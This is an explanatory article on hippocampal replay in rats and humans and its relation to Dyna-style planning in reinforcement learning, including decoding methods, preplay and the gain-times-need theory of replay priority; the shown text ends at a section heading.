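# Hippocampal replay and planning inside learned world models

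## What are hippocampal replay and learning from a world model?

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that supports memory for places and events. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reports that people with hippocampal damage lose autobiographical memories and struggle to navigate flexibly and to imagine the future. Hippocampal replay is a brief, time-compressed sequence of hippocampal activity that represents a path or series of events the animal is not currently experiencing. For example, a rat sitting still beside its food can reactivate the cells that fired along more than a metre of track in a fifth of a second.

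Some artificial agents do something comparable. They learn a world model, which predicts what follows from an action in a given state, and then use trajectories generated by the model to improve their behaviour. Dyna, an algorithm from 1990, showed how an agent could do this, and an influential theory of replay is now based on it.

### Reading a path from place cells

Most of the evidence comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampal regions CA1 and CA3 that each fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. One cell may fire near the door of an enclosure and another by the far wall, and in a different enclosure the same cells' place fields are arranged differently. A single cell indicates the animal's position only roughly, but by recording a few dozen together, researchers can locate a running rat to within several centimetres.

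Davidson, Kloosterman and Wilson (2009), in *Hippocampal Replay of Extended Experience*, worked with an unusually long track of 10.3 metres. While four rats ran along it, the researchers measured how fast each recorded unit fired at each position. They could then work backwards from spikes to position. The usual method is Bayes' rule, with no position favoured in advance and with spikes treated as random events at a known rate:

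P(x | spikes) ∝ ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x))

Here fᵢ(x) is the firing rate of cell i at position x, nᵢ is the number of spikes it fired in the time window, and τ is the window's length. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second inside its place field and once every two seconds elsewhere. If it fires one spike in a 20-millisecond window, a position inside the field becomes about 27 times as probable as a position outside it. Multiplying such ratios across all the cells gives a probability for every point on the track.

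Davidson and colleagues tested the decoder on running rats in half-second windows and found median errors of 7 to 9 centimetres. They then applied it in 20-millisecond windows to bursts of activity while the rats paused. In one event, the decoded position moved from the 8-metre mark to the 2-metre mark while the rat stood still at 9 metres.

A smooth path can also turn up by chance, so the researchers fitted a constant-speed trajectory to each event and compared the fit with those of thousands of scrambled versions. They scrambled the data by shifting the position estimates, by swapping place fields between units, and by assembling fake events out of pieces of real ones. An event counted as replay only if it fit the trajectory better than all three kinds of scrambled data at the 1% level. That was 16% of the candidates, and 33% of those longer than a quarter of a second.

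The choice of comparison matters because some kinds of scrambling are too lenient, so noise gets counted as replay. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* reports that individual replay events are still difficult to detect after decades of research. Most studies still match resting activity to a template recorded while the animal ran.

### Kinds of replay, and how theta sweeps differ

Most recorded replay coincides with a sharp-wave ripple, a short burst of synchronised hippocampal activity that typically lasts 30 to 100 milliseconds. A replay usually lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and traces a path about twenty times as fast as the animal ran it. On the long track, the median replay speed was 8 metres per second, while the normal running speed was about half a metre per second. At that replay speed, a path of several metres takes longer to replay than any single ripple lasts, and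 Davidson and colleagues found that long replays continued coherently across a series of ripples.

Ripples and high speed do not reliably define replay. In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) searched for smoothly moving decoded positions in paused rats without first looking for ripples. About 20% of the replays they found occurred without a ripple or a burst of population firing. These events averaged 270 milliseconds, and some lasted a second. *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, which decoded activity in 2-millisecond steps, reported replay at the pace of ordinary movement. A detector designed to find fast events during ripples will therefore miss some replays.

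Researchers first found replay during sleep. In an early experiment that Ólafsdóttir and colleagues recount, pairs of place cells that fired together while a rat foraged also fired together in the sleep that followed, but not in the sleep beforehand. Later recordings found awake replay in rats that had paused to eat, groom or choose a direction. Awake replay often begins at the animal's location, but it can also begin elsewhere. On a long track, 40% of events began within half a metre of the rat and 51% began at least a metre away. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* reports replay in resting bats, whose neurons reproduced the sequences of earlier flights.

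Forward replay preserves the order in which the animal visited the places, and reverse replay inverts it. Researchers can tell them apart on a narrow track because many place cells there fire in only one direction of travel. If the decoded position moves from east to west but the active cells are ones that fire when the rat runs east, the replay is in reverse. Of the 263 replays that Davidson and colleagues identified, 40% ran forward, 26% ran in reverse, and the remaining third had no consistent direction. According to *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, forward replay is more common before a run and during sleep, and reverse replay at the end of a run.

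Theta sweeps can look much like replay once decoded. A theta sweep is a short run of activity representing positions ahead of the animal. It occurs while the animal is engaged in a task and a 6 to 10 Hz theta rhythm runs through the hippocampus, whereas during ordinary replay the animal is still and that rhythm is absent. Each sweep covers a short distance and fits inside one theta cycle of about 125 milliseconds. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded rats foraging in an open arena and measured hippocampal sweeps averaging 27 centimetres. The sweeps alternated between the left and right of the head from one cycle to the next, and extended into places the rats had never visited and could not reach. They also persisted during REM sleep, so behavioural state only roughly distinguishes sweeps from replay.

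It is still unclear what sweeps are for. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, found that sweeps in five rats pointed towards a remembered goal even when the rat was facing or moving another way. They pointed more closely towards the goal before correct choices. But a sweep down each arm of a maze in turn does not establish that the rat is comparing the arms. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* simulated sweeps that alternated left and right regardless of the maze's shape, and the decoded result still appeared to visit one arm and then the other.

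### Learning the value of a turn

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. A maze with five places is enough to introduce its terms. A start box opens into a corridor, which leads to a junction with two arms. The left arm is empty, and the right arm contains food. A trial ends when the animal enters either arm.

Each place is a state, and each move out of it is an action. The reward is 1 for reaching the food and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and the best action at every later step. With γ = 0.9, turning right at the junction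 is worth 1, going forward in the corridor is worth 0.9, and leaving the start box is worth 0.81.

The agent has to discover these numbers. It starts with zeros and improves them by value backups. A value backup updates the estimated worth of an action from its reward and the worth of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate β determines how far each backup moves the estimate, r is the reward, and s′ is the next state, whose value is that of its best action. If β = 0.5 and the animal happens to turn right on its first trip and finds food, the estimate for that turn becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5. The estimates for the corridor and the start box are still zero, because the animal passed through both before it found food. On the second trip the corridor's estimate rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, but the start box's estimate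 stays at zero until the third trip.

An agent that learns only in this way is model-free. It stores action values and corrects them after each real step. The bracketed term, the prediction error, resembles the brief responses of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which is much of the evidence that brains learn by something like model-free updating. A model-based agent instead learns which state and reward follow each action, and computes action values from them.

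Model-based and model-free learning lead to different behavior when something changes far from where the agent makes its choice. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) uses two classic tests that go back to the psychologist Edward Tolman. In latent learning, an animal explores a maze without reward and then learns that food has appeared at one spot. In a detour test, a barrier closes the familiar route. A model-based agent can pick the right path on its next attempt, but a model-free agent cannot, because its stored values at the start do not change until it has travelled from there to the altered place. Animals sometimes pass these tests immediately and sometimes carry on with the old habit.

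This kind of flexibility requires computation. In decision-time planning, the agent simulates its options immediately before acting, and the number of possible futures grows quickly with each step it looks ahead. Dyna does much of this computation before the agent needs to make a decision.

### Dyna, step by step

Richard Sutton proposed Dyna while at GTE Laboratories. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, he applies the same learning rule to real and simulated experience. Dyna-Q, the version that learns action values, repeats the following cycle.

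1. The agent acts in the real environment and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It makes a value backup from that result.
3. It updates its world model to record what the action led to.
4. It picks a state and an action, takes the reward and next state from the model instead of the world, and makes another backup. It repeats this step a set number of times before acting again.

In the five-place maze, the fourth step can begin as soon as the animal has eaten for the first time. One simulated move from the corridor to the junction raises the corridor's estimate to 0.225. A simulated move from the start box to the corridor then raises the start box's estimate to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.225), or about 0.1. The whole route now has some value after one real trip. Simulating these moves in the opposite order would have left the start box at zero, because the corridor's estimate would still have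 been zero when the start box was updated.

Sutton tested the idea in a 6 by 9 maze with walls, using an algorithm similar to Dyna-Q that stores its policy separately. The agent made 0, 10 or 100 simulated moves for every real one. With 100, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without simulation had learned only the last step before the goal, while the agent with 100 simulated moves already had a policy covering much of the maze.

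Simulated moves take computing time, but they spare the agent from walking, which is slow and risky in a real maze. The agent also has little to compute when it acts, since it only looks up the best stored value.

### Why neuroscientists took up Dyna

Replay happens during quiet wakefulness and sleep, which Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, identify with Dyna's offline phase. Planning does not delay behaviour at these times, and they point out that it produces a policy the animal can later execute with little computation. The order of replay also fits Dyna. The most efficient order of backups after finding food is junction, corridor, start box, which is the order of reverse replay at the end of a run. Replay also includes places far from the animal, which learning from current sensation alone cannot explain. The theory that Antonov and Dayan extend uses the gain and need of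 each backup to predict which should come first. Gain is how much an update would improve the choice made at a state, and need is how often the agent expects to visit that state.

Human evidence offers some support. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, a brain-imaging study whose hypothesis came from Dyna, found that signs of replay during rest went with later changes in choice after rewards had changed, though this is only a correlation. In the rat recordings, a decoder recovers a series of positions from place cells, but not a predicted reward or a change in an action's estimated value. The claim that each replayed step performs a value backup is therefore an inference from timing, order and later behaviour. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* offers a rival explanation, in which associations between items and their contexts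 produce the shifts between forward and reverse replay.

Dyna also doesn't specify where the simulated steps come from. Russek and colleagues note that an agent can draw them from a learned model or repeat transitions it has stored. Stored transitions can be out of date, but they all happened, while a learned model can also produce steps that are impossible.

### When the model is wrong

Sutton expected world models to contain errors. His later article, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, refers to "ofttimes incorrect world models", and the earlier paper includes two experiments in which the maze changes after the agent has learned it.

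In the blocking experiment, a barrier closed the short path after 1,000 steps and a longer path opened. Dyna-Q found the new route after about 800 steps, while the version with a separate policy earned almost no more reward. In the shortcut experiment, the long path stayed open and a shorter one appeared after 3,000 steps. Ordinary Dyna-Q never found the shorter path. Only the agent with an exploration bonus did. This bonus adds value to an uncertain action because trying it may teach the agent something useful. Sutton made the bonus proportional to the square root of the time since the agent had last tried the action. While the maze stayed the same, the agent with the bonus collected slightly less reward.

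The two results differ because of where the model's errors lie. If the model still contains a path that has vanished, the agent follows it to the barrier and corrects the model after the collision. But the agent has no such chance to correct a model that lacks a new shortcut, because it keeps to the familiar route, where nothing it encounters contradicts the model.

An agent that learns from a simulation needs less real experience, but it also learns the simulation's errors. Suppose someone moves the food in the five-place maze to the left arm after the animal's first trip. Ten simulated right turns from the old model will raise the estimate for turning right from 0.5 to more than 0.999, even though there is no food there. Agents such as Dreamer, which train largely on rollouts from a neural-network world model, face a harder version of this problem called model exploitation, in which a policy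 scores well in the model because the model is wrong and does worse in the real environment. Animals' maps are also incomplete and out of date, so if replay trains their behaviour as Dyna suggests, they run the same risk. What limits the harm in an animal, how good is the evidence for each proposed limit, and would any of these limits protect an artificial agent?

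## Does replay repeat the past or construct new trajectories?

During replay, the hippocampus could rehearse a route that never existed only if it builds new trajectories, as a learned world model can, instead of repeating stored ones.

Early recordings could hardly show whether replay repeats the past or constructs new trajectories. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* points out that most of them came from simple tracks on which animals ran the same path repeatedly. On such a track, a replay of one particular run looks just like a replay drawn from a general map.

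### Routes the rat never took

In *Hippocampal replay is not a simple function of experience*, Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2010) recorded rats in a maze with a central corridor and two loops leading back to the start. The rats had to run the left loop in some blocks of laps, run the right loop in others, and alternate in the rest. The rats always ran forwards. A rat could therefore run one loop many times in a row without entering the other.

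The loop in current use did not dominate replay, as it would have if replay repeated recent experience. *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*, a review that discusses the experiment, reports that the intervals between running a stretch of the maze and replaying it looked as they would if experience made no difference. They did not fit replay of the latest laps or replay in proportion to all laps so far.

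The rats' hippocampi also produced sequences that led from the left arm straight to the right arm. The rats had always entered the arms from the central corridor, so none of them had ever made that journey. They had covered all of the ground, but half of it only in the opposite direction. The sequences combined familiar places into a new route that a rat could physically have followed. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, found that replay also rerouted when they moved the barriers in a maze.

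Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, studied place cell activity for space that rats had not yet entered. Four rats ran 20 laps on the stem of a T-shaped track. A grille of wooden bars blocked the two arms but let the rats see them. The researchers then put food at the end of one arm, and one of them stood beside it to attract the rat's interest. After at least an hour's rest in a small enclosure, the rats were allowed to run on both arms. The researchers used the order in which place cells fired during those runs as a template and compared it with the activity from the earlier rest.

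Of 1,628 bursts of activity, 120 (7.37%) matched the template for the arm that had held food, compared with 4.86% in scrambled data. That is about 40 more matches than expected by chance, across four rats. The match rate for the arm without food did not differ reliably from chance (4.41% against 4.22%). Bayesian decoding gave the same pattern in the three rats with enough cells for it.

All four rats turned towards the cued arm once the barrier was gone, which is consistent with the sequences being plans. However, sequences leading away from the food were as common as sequences leading to it, and a plan to fetch food does not obviously need both. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues left open whether the hippocampus was simulating the trip or whether existing groups of cells are more easily recruited to represent places that matter to the animal.

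### Random walks and avoided paths

In *Hippocampal reactivation of random trajectories resembling Brownian diffusion*, Stella, Baracskay and colleagues (2019) let four rats chase food pellets around a circular arena 1.2 metres across. The rats had no fixed route to store. As each rat rested afterwards in a separate box, the researchers simultaneously recorded 100 to 383 of its likely pyramidal cells, the cell type that includes place cells.

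They asked how quickly each replayed path moved away from any point along it. For many kinds of movement this follows a power law:

distance ∝ time^α

The exponent α describes how distance grows with time (distance ∝ time^α). A point moving steadily in a straight line has α = 1, so it gets four times as far in four times the time. A speck of dust jittering in water, an example of Brownian motion, has α = 0.5 and gets only twice as far. The replays had exponents close to 0.5. The rats' real paths did not fit Brownian motion, and neither did the paths decoded from their place cells while they moved, so the decoder is unlikely to have produced the randomness. Replays also started almost anywhere in the arena, regardless of where the rats had spent their time. Such a process will produce mostly paths that the animal never took.

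On a narrow track the picture is different. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* models the replayed position as a steady drift plus random jitter, which gives

mean squared distance = (λΔt)² + σ²Δt

where λ is the drift speed, σ is the size of the jitter and Δt is the elapsed time. With λ = 4 metres per second and σ = 0.8, drift accounts for a fifth of the squared distance after 10 milliseconds and about 70% after 100. Pure Brownian motion has no drift, so only the second term remains. In recordings from four rats on a 1.8-metre track, events with a clear sequence had exponents of 0.89 when the rats were awake and 0.75 in the sleep after running. Simulated random walks gave 0.49.

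The same data suggest how a mixture of different events might look like a random walk. Sleep ripples included events that drifted, events that stayed at one position and events that jumped about without order. Pooled together, they had an exponent of 0.57, close to the Brownian value. This result does not transfer directly from a track to an open arena, but Stella and colleagues' exponent could also be an average over unlike events. If so, the claims that sleep replay is random and that most of its paths are new would both need another look.

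Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that for about three seconds after a rat stopped, its replays avoided the path it had just taken and mostly followed the upcoming path. Later in the pause, replay of the past predominated. They had already reported this early predominance of the upcoming path in *Self-avoidance dominates the selection of hippocampal replay*.

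This avoidance is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Dyna, in which the path that has just led to food should be updated first. Mallory and colleagues reproduced it in a model network with neuronal fatigue, meaning cells that have recently fired are temporarily harder to activate. Running the path fatigues its cells, so activity spreads to other cells instead. This mechanism does not require the brain to judge that another path would be more useful.

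### Preplay, or sequences before any experience

Some researchers have reported preplay, in which cells fire in the same order that they later fire in a place the animal has not yet entered. One example is the cued arm, which the rats had seen but not entered. A stronger claim is that the sequences exist before the animal has any contact with the place. On this view, the hippocampus contains preconfigured chains of cells and maps a new track onto one of them.

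The evidence for the stronger claim is weak. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also recorded their rats before the animals had seen any of the track. Sequences matched the stem, which the rats were about to run, in 4.12% of events, compared with 4.08% expected by chance. A second test of the same data narrowly missed significance, and the researchers said that more data or a simpler environment might have revealed some preplay. Stella and colleagues checked rest events against an arena their rats would explore next. Fewer than 0.5% passed the quality threshold, no more than in scrambled data. The researchers saw hints that some cells already fired together, but found no ordered path.

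*Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* offers a reason why laboratories disagree. It compares 6,749 ripples from sleep before running with three kinds of scrambled data. The first scrambles the time bins within each event, which destroys any order, and the real events were slightly more sequential than these. The other two keep the timing but break the link between the cells and the track, either by swapping the cells' identities or by shifting their place fields. The real events did not stand out from these. So the cells may have fired in some order, but there is no good evidence that the order represented the track.

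Long sequences were especially rare before running. Sequences longer than 100 milliseconds occurred in 0.64% of ripples before running, 4.21% in sleep afterwards and 16.07% in awake rest, after subtracting the level in time-scrambled data. Even the 0.64% could come from earlier experience of similar tracks. Replay develops quickly with experience. In *Hippocampal replays appear after a single experience and incorporate greater detail*, Berners-Lee, Feng and colleagues recorded sustained replay after a rat had explored a track just once.

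### How the brain could assemble a new path

Noise is enough to produce some novelty. Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, study artificial neural networks that learn to track position from velocity. To do this well despite internal noise, a network has to learn to pull its activity back towards patterns that are typical of waking movement. Without any input, each step reduces to

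change in activity = σ² Δt ∇log p(r) + noise

Here r is the network's activity, σ² is the strength of the noise, and p(r) is how common that activity was during waking. The noise perturbs the activity, and the learned gradient term pulls it back towards more familiar patterns. The resulting path resembles those the network has experienced.

Such a path can get stuck around a favourite spot. Adding fatigue pushes it out and encourages transitions that never occurred during waking, but also slows the replay. In the simulations, adding momentum as well restored the speed. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* likewise finds that changing the strength of fatigue in a model changes how widely replay spreads. In both models, novelty comes from the network's dynamics and doesn't require a goal.

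Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, propose a more purposeful process, in which hippocampal cells combine signals from cells elsewhere that work the same way in every environment. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced positions. Object-vector cells fire when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object, whatever the object is and wherever it stands. A hippocampal cell binds the two, so five grid cells and four object-vector cells yield twenty combinations. One combination might represent "here, with food three steps to the north".

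The advantage is that the animal can work out where an object lies relative to a place without going there. If food lies to the east and the animal goes north, the food is now to the south-east, and this holds in any room. Replay could start at a newly found object, move outward through the map and store the vector to the object at each place. When the animal later reached one of those places, it would already have the information to choose a direction.

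Bakermans and colleagues trained two simulated agents to pick the best move, one from its position alone and the other from its vectors to walls and rewards. Both did well in the environment they had trained in. When the researchers rearranged the walls and rewards, only the agent with vectors still found its way.

Two sets of rat recordings contain possible traces of this process. After a rat discovered a landmark, replay events starting there preceded new firing fields at distant places, and the changes matched the replayed locations. When the landmark moved, a new field appeared at the same distance and direction from the landmark's new position. This is the most specific evidence that replay constructs something, but it rests on timing and location, and finding the landmark might have caused both the replay and the new fields. If the theory is right, misjudging a landmark would give the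 animal wrong directions at every place the replay reached.

The replay in this theory fills in a map, whereas a Dyna backup changes the estimated value of an action. Other proposals are broader. *Generative replay across hippocampal-neocortical circuits* (2026) connects activity during ripples to inferences between events that an animal never experienced together. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, argue that the hippocampus learns the hidden causes of sensory input and can produce new samples from them. They predict that the medial entorhinal cortex, which contains grid cells, keeps these samples plausible by imposing its learned structure on replay. Silencing it during ripples would test this directly, since replayed sequences should then become increasingly implausible.

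Experiments with people can test whether replay constructs sequences that aren't spatial. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience* (2019), Yunzhe Liu and colleagues taught participants a rule for ordering objects, then showed them new objects in a scrambled order. They recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. During the rest that followed, activity patterns for the new objects recurred in rapid sequences, in the order the rule implied rather than the order in which participants had seen them.

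In *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* (2023), Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues asked participants to work out how to assemble shapes from building blocks. As people solved each puzzle, replay sequences joined blocks into possible arrangements and converged on the correct one. Something in the brain must have rejected the wrong arrangements, but the recordings do not show that replay did this.

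### New sequences from old associations

CMR-replay, the model in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, produces new sequences through ordinary memory recall. Its "context" is a running average of recently active items, in which older ones fade. As the animal passes through a series of places, the model associates each place with the context at that moment. Neighbouring places have similar contexts because mostly the same items were active shortly before each one.

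At rest, the model first activates one place, either at random if the animal is asleep or under the influence of its surroundings if it is awake. That place brings back its context, which activates other places according to how strongly they are associated with it. The model picks one of these that it has not yet used, updates the context, and repeats the cycle. The sequence has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each step.

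In Gupta and colleagues' maze, the end of the central corridor joins both arms. A sequence can therefore run backwards along the left arm to the junction and continue into the right arm without the model searching for a shortcut. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* also produces shortcuts in a simplified version of this maze. Its model selects stored experiences partly at random, and the shortcuts depend on that randomness and on how strongly the simulated rat has experienced each part of the maze.

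CMR-replay does not estimate value. It replays rewarded places more often only because it forms associations faster when something salient happens. So neither a novel route nor more frequent replay of rewarded places can establish that replay is planning.

The model also has weaknesses. It was designed to match the general pattern of results across many experiments, not their exact numbers. It relies on the assumption that some unidentified inhibitory process holds back well-practised sequences. Without this process, the strongest memories would replay most and grow even stronger. The cued arm in Ólafsdóttir and colleagues' experiment seems harder for the model to explain, because the rats had never passed through the places on that arm in any order, although they might have learned an order by looking along it.

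### What decoders miss and what they create

All the rat studies infer a path from spikes, and the method can distort that path. A decoder built from one track assigns every burst to some position on that track, even if the activity concerns another environment or no place at all. One result is that the decoded position can appear to stand still, as it did for nearly half of the awake ripple time in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*. More than 50 milliseconds of stillness appeared in 53% of real awake ripples, but also in 44 to 56% of scrambled ones, depending on the method. The similar rates cast doubt on how much slow replay there is in recordings such as those in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*.

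In 2025, Widloski and Foster found replays that occurred without ripples. When they matched events with and without ripples for the amount of spiking, the decoded paths were equally clear, so the replays without ripples are not just poor-quality noise.

They also found that ripples tended to occur when the replayed path crossed particular parts of the arena, regardless of where the rat was. These zones carried more spatial information than expected by chance in 35 of 37 sessions, and replays did not visit them unusually often. A study that includes only events with ripples will therefore favour paths through those zones, which is a problem when counting how often replay follows familiar or new routes.

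Human studies have a weaker signal. The usual method, temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM), tests whether the pattern for one picture tends to follow the pattern for another after a fixed delay, averaged over minutes, so it does not pick out single replays. Simon Kern and colleagues, in *Challenges in Replay Detection by TDLM in Post-Encoding Resting State*, found no replay in people resting after a learning task. They then inserted artificial replays into a recording from before the experiment, and their analysis detected them only when there was more than one per second. Their negative result is therefore weak evidence that replay was absent. This low sensitivity also makes positive findings from short rests, including those on inferred order, harder to interpret until other groups have repeated them.

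### Producing a route and judging it

The shortcuts in Gupta and colleagues' maze and the sequences for the cued arm are good evidence that the hippocampus generates some paths the animal has never taken. How common they are is less certain, because the estimate depends on the maze, the detector and the kind of scrambling. Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022), in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, use "generativity" for the brain's ability to represent anything other than the actual present. This definition includes even a faithful replay of yesterday's run, and it does not require mental imagery, awareness or any assessment of the result.

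To evaluate a route, the brain would have to attach an estimate of reward or danger to it and change something as a result. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues raised the possibility that forward sequences simulate a path and reverse sequences then evaluate it, but their recordings contained only positions. Nalluru and colleagues predict that replay assigns credit to neutral events, and propose testing this by blocking the dopamine input to the hippocampus. *Awake replay* (2025) finds only marginal evidence that replay contributes to choices made on the spot. A new path in a rat's replay might be an option the rat is considering or just the result of drifting activity.

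## Which simulated experiences come first?

A rat that pauses for a few seconds has time to replay only a few paths, and most possible paths would teach it nothing. The order of simulated moves also matters, as in the five-place maze, but basic Dyna picks moves at random, so it wastes most of its simulated moves in a large maze. Computer scientists had found better ways to order them by the early 1990s, and a leading theory of replay builds on their work.

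### Starting from a surprise

In *Prioritized Sweeping*, Moore and Atkeson (1993) made the order depend on surprise. Their agent records which states lead to which. When a state's value changes, the agent gives each state that leads to it a priority equal to the probability of that move times the size of the change. It updates the state with the highest priority, uses any change to set priorities for the states that lead to that one, and repeats until it runs out of time. In the five-place maze, the first food raises the junction's value from 0 to 0.5. The corridor always leads to the junction, so it gets a priority of 0.5. The start box gets a priority once the corridor's value has changed.

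Prioritised experience replay, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies a similar idea to agents that store past transitions instead of learning a model. The agent replays a transition more often if the last prediction error for that transition was large.

Both methods treat good and bad surprises alike. They also ignore whether the new information would change what the agent does, and prioritised sweeping ignores whether the agent is likely to return to the state. In 2018 the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a theory of hippocampal replay that includes both factors.

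### Gain times need

Mattar and Daw asked how much extra reward an agent can expect from carrying out one particular backup. As Antonov and Dayan explain, this is the value of the agent's present state s under its policy after the backup, minus the value of that state under its policy before:

priority = V_new(s) − V_old(s)

A backup changes the estimated value of one action, aₖ, in one state, sₖ. The agent's choices can therefore change only at sₖ, and all the extra reward comes from visits to that state. This lets the difference split into two factors:

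priority(sₖ, aₖ) = Gain(sₖ, aₖ) × Need(sₖ)

Gain is the extra reward per visit:

Gain(sₖ, aₖ) = Σₐ [π_new(a | sₖ) − π_old(a | sₖ)] × Q_new(sₖ, a)

Here π_old(a | sₖ) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state sₖ before the backup, and π_new(a | sₖ) is the probability afterwards. Q_new(sₖ, a) is the estimated value of action a after the backup, and the sum covers every action available at sₖ.

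Need is the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less:

Need(sₖ) = Σᵢ γⁱ × P(Sₜ₊ᵢ = sₖ | Sₜ = s), for i = 0, 1, 2, …

Sₜ is the agent's state now, at time t, and Sₜ₊ᵢ is its state i steps later. P is the probability that an agent now at s will be at sₖ after i steps if it keeps following its old policy. γ is the discount factor.

The split into gain and need comes from expanding the difference in value one step at a time. If the agent is in a state other than sₖ, the backup does not affect its next choice, so the difference in value there is γ times the expected difference at the next state. Repeating this for later states, each visit to sₖ contributes the gain, multiplied by γ once for every step taken to get there. Need is the expected sum of these discount factors over all visits to sₖ.

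An exact calculation of gain would use the actions' true values. The agent doesn't know these, so the formula uses the agent's estimates.

### A junction three steps away

Suppose a rat stands three steps from a junction, is certain to reach it, and will pass it only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the junction's need is 0.9³ = 0.729. The rat currently values the left turn at 4 and the right turn at 2. It is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the higher value. The table shows four backups, each starting from these values.

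| Backup | Size of change | Choice afterwards | Gain | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right rises from 2 to 6 | 4 | Right | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1.458 |
| Right rises from 2 to 3 | 1 | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Left rises from 4 to 7 | 3 | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Left falls from 4 to 1 | 3 | Right | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.729 |

Prioritised sweeping would give the last two backups equal priority, because the change is the same size. Under gain and need, only the second matters, because the rat would still turn left after learning from the first that the left turn is even better than expected.

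Gain can also be negative if the agent sometimes takes the weaker action. Softmax, a common rule for choosing actions, makes better actions more likely without excluding the others. Under this rule, raising the right turn's value from 2 to 3 could increase the chance of turning right from 12% to 27%. The left turn is still better by 1, so the agent would lose about 0.15 per visit.

Now suppose the value of 6 was a mistake. The model contains an open door on the right with food behind it, but the door is actually shut and turning right is still worth only 2. The backup keeps its priority of 1.458, because the formula uses the estimated value and has no term for how reliable the model is. After the backup, the rat turns right and gets 2 instead of 4, so the update reduces the rat's actual return by 2 × 0.729 = 1.458, the same amount the formula predicted it would add.

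This last step is an inference from the formula, because Mattar and Daw did not simulate a false door. Their agents started with a complete and correct list of what each move does, in mazes whose layout never changed. Antonov and Dayan, who have extended the gain and need terms to uncertain environments, note that the original theory assumes the environment is fully known.

### Backwards after food, forwards before a run

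When the agent finds unexpected food, updating the action that led to it has a high gain. That update raises the value of the state where the agent took the action, so updating the action that led to that state now has a high gain too. Repeating this produces a reverse sequence that starts at the food. Need keeps the sequence close to the route the agent expects to take on its next trip, whereas prioritised sweeping tends to spread out to every state that leads to the food.

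Before a run, the agent has usually learned nothing new since its last backups, so differences in gain are small and need has more influence on the order. Need is highest where the agent stands and declines along its expected route. In the simulations, the agent can also extend a forward sequence by one place and use the result to update every action along the way. The gain of this longer backup is the sum of the gains for those actions, and its need is that of the last place.

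This matches the timing of replay in rats. In recordings by Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki, 841 of 887 forward sequences came before a run, and 395 of 464 reverse sequences came after one.

However, some of the simulated sequences may depend on a programming choice. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann and Cheng, 2023) reports that the original implementation gives every backup a tiny minimum gain so that priorities never fall to zero, and adds these minimums together along a forward sequence. Longer sequences therefore get higher priority even when the agent has nothing to learn. When Diekmann and Cheng applied the minimum only once per sequence, the model became less able to produce sequences during simulated sleep.

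The effects of changing a reward are stronger evidence for gain. Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster varied the reward at one end of a track. Rats produced more reverse replay when the reward grew and less when it disappeared, while forward replay hardly changed. Surprise alone doesn't explain this result, because missing food is also surprising and should have increased replay. Under the gain formula, replaying the missing food is useful only if it leads the rat to a better action, and the track offered none.

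A rat can avoid a shock by staying away, so learning that an action leads to a shock has a high gain. Wu and colleagues found that rats replayed the path to a place where they had been shocked, and then did not go there. In this theory, replaying a path can help the animal decide not to take it.

Mattar and Daw reproduced these patterns without fitting their model to the data. But the experiments came before the model, so the match supports it less strongly than a successful prediction would have.

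### Surprise or reward?

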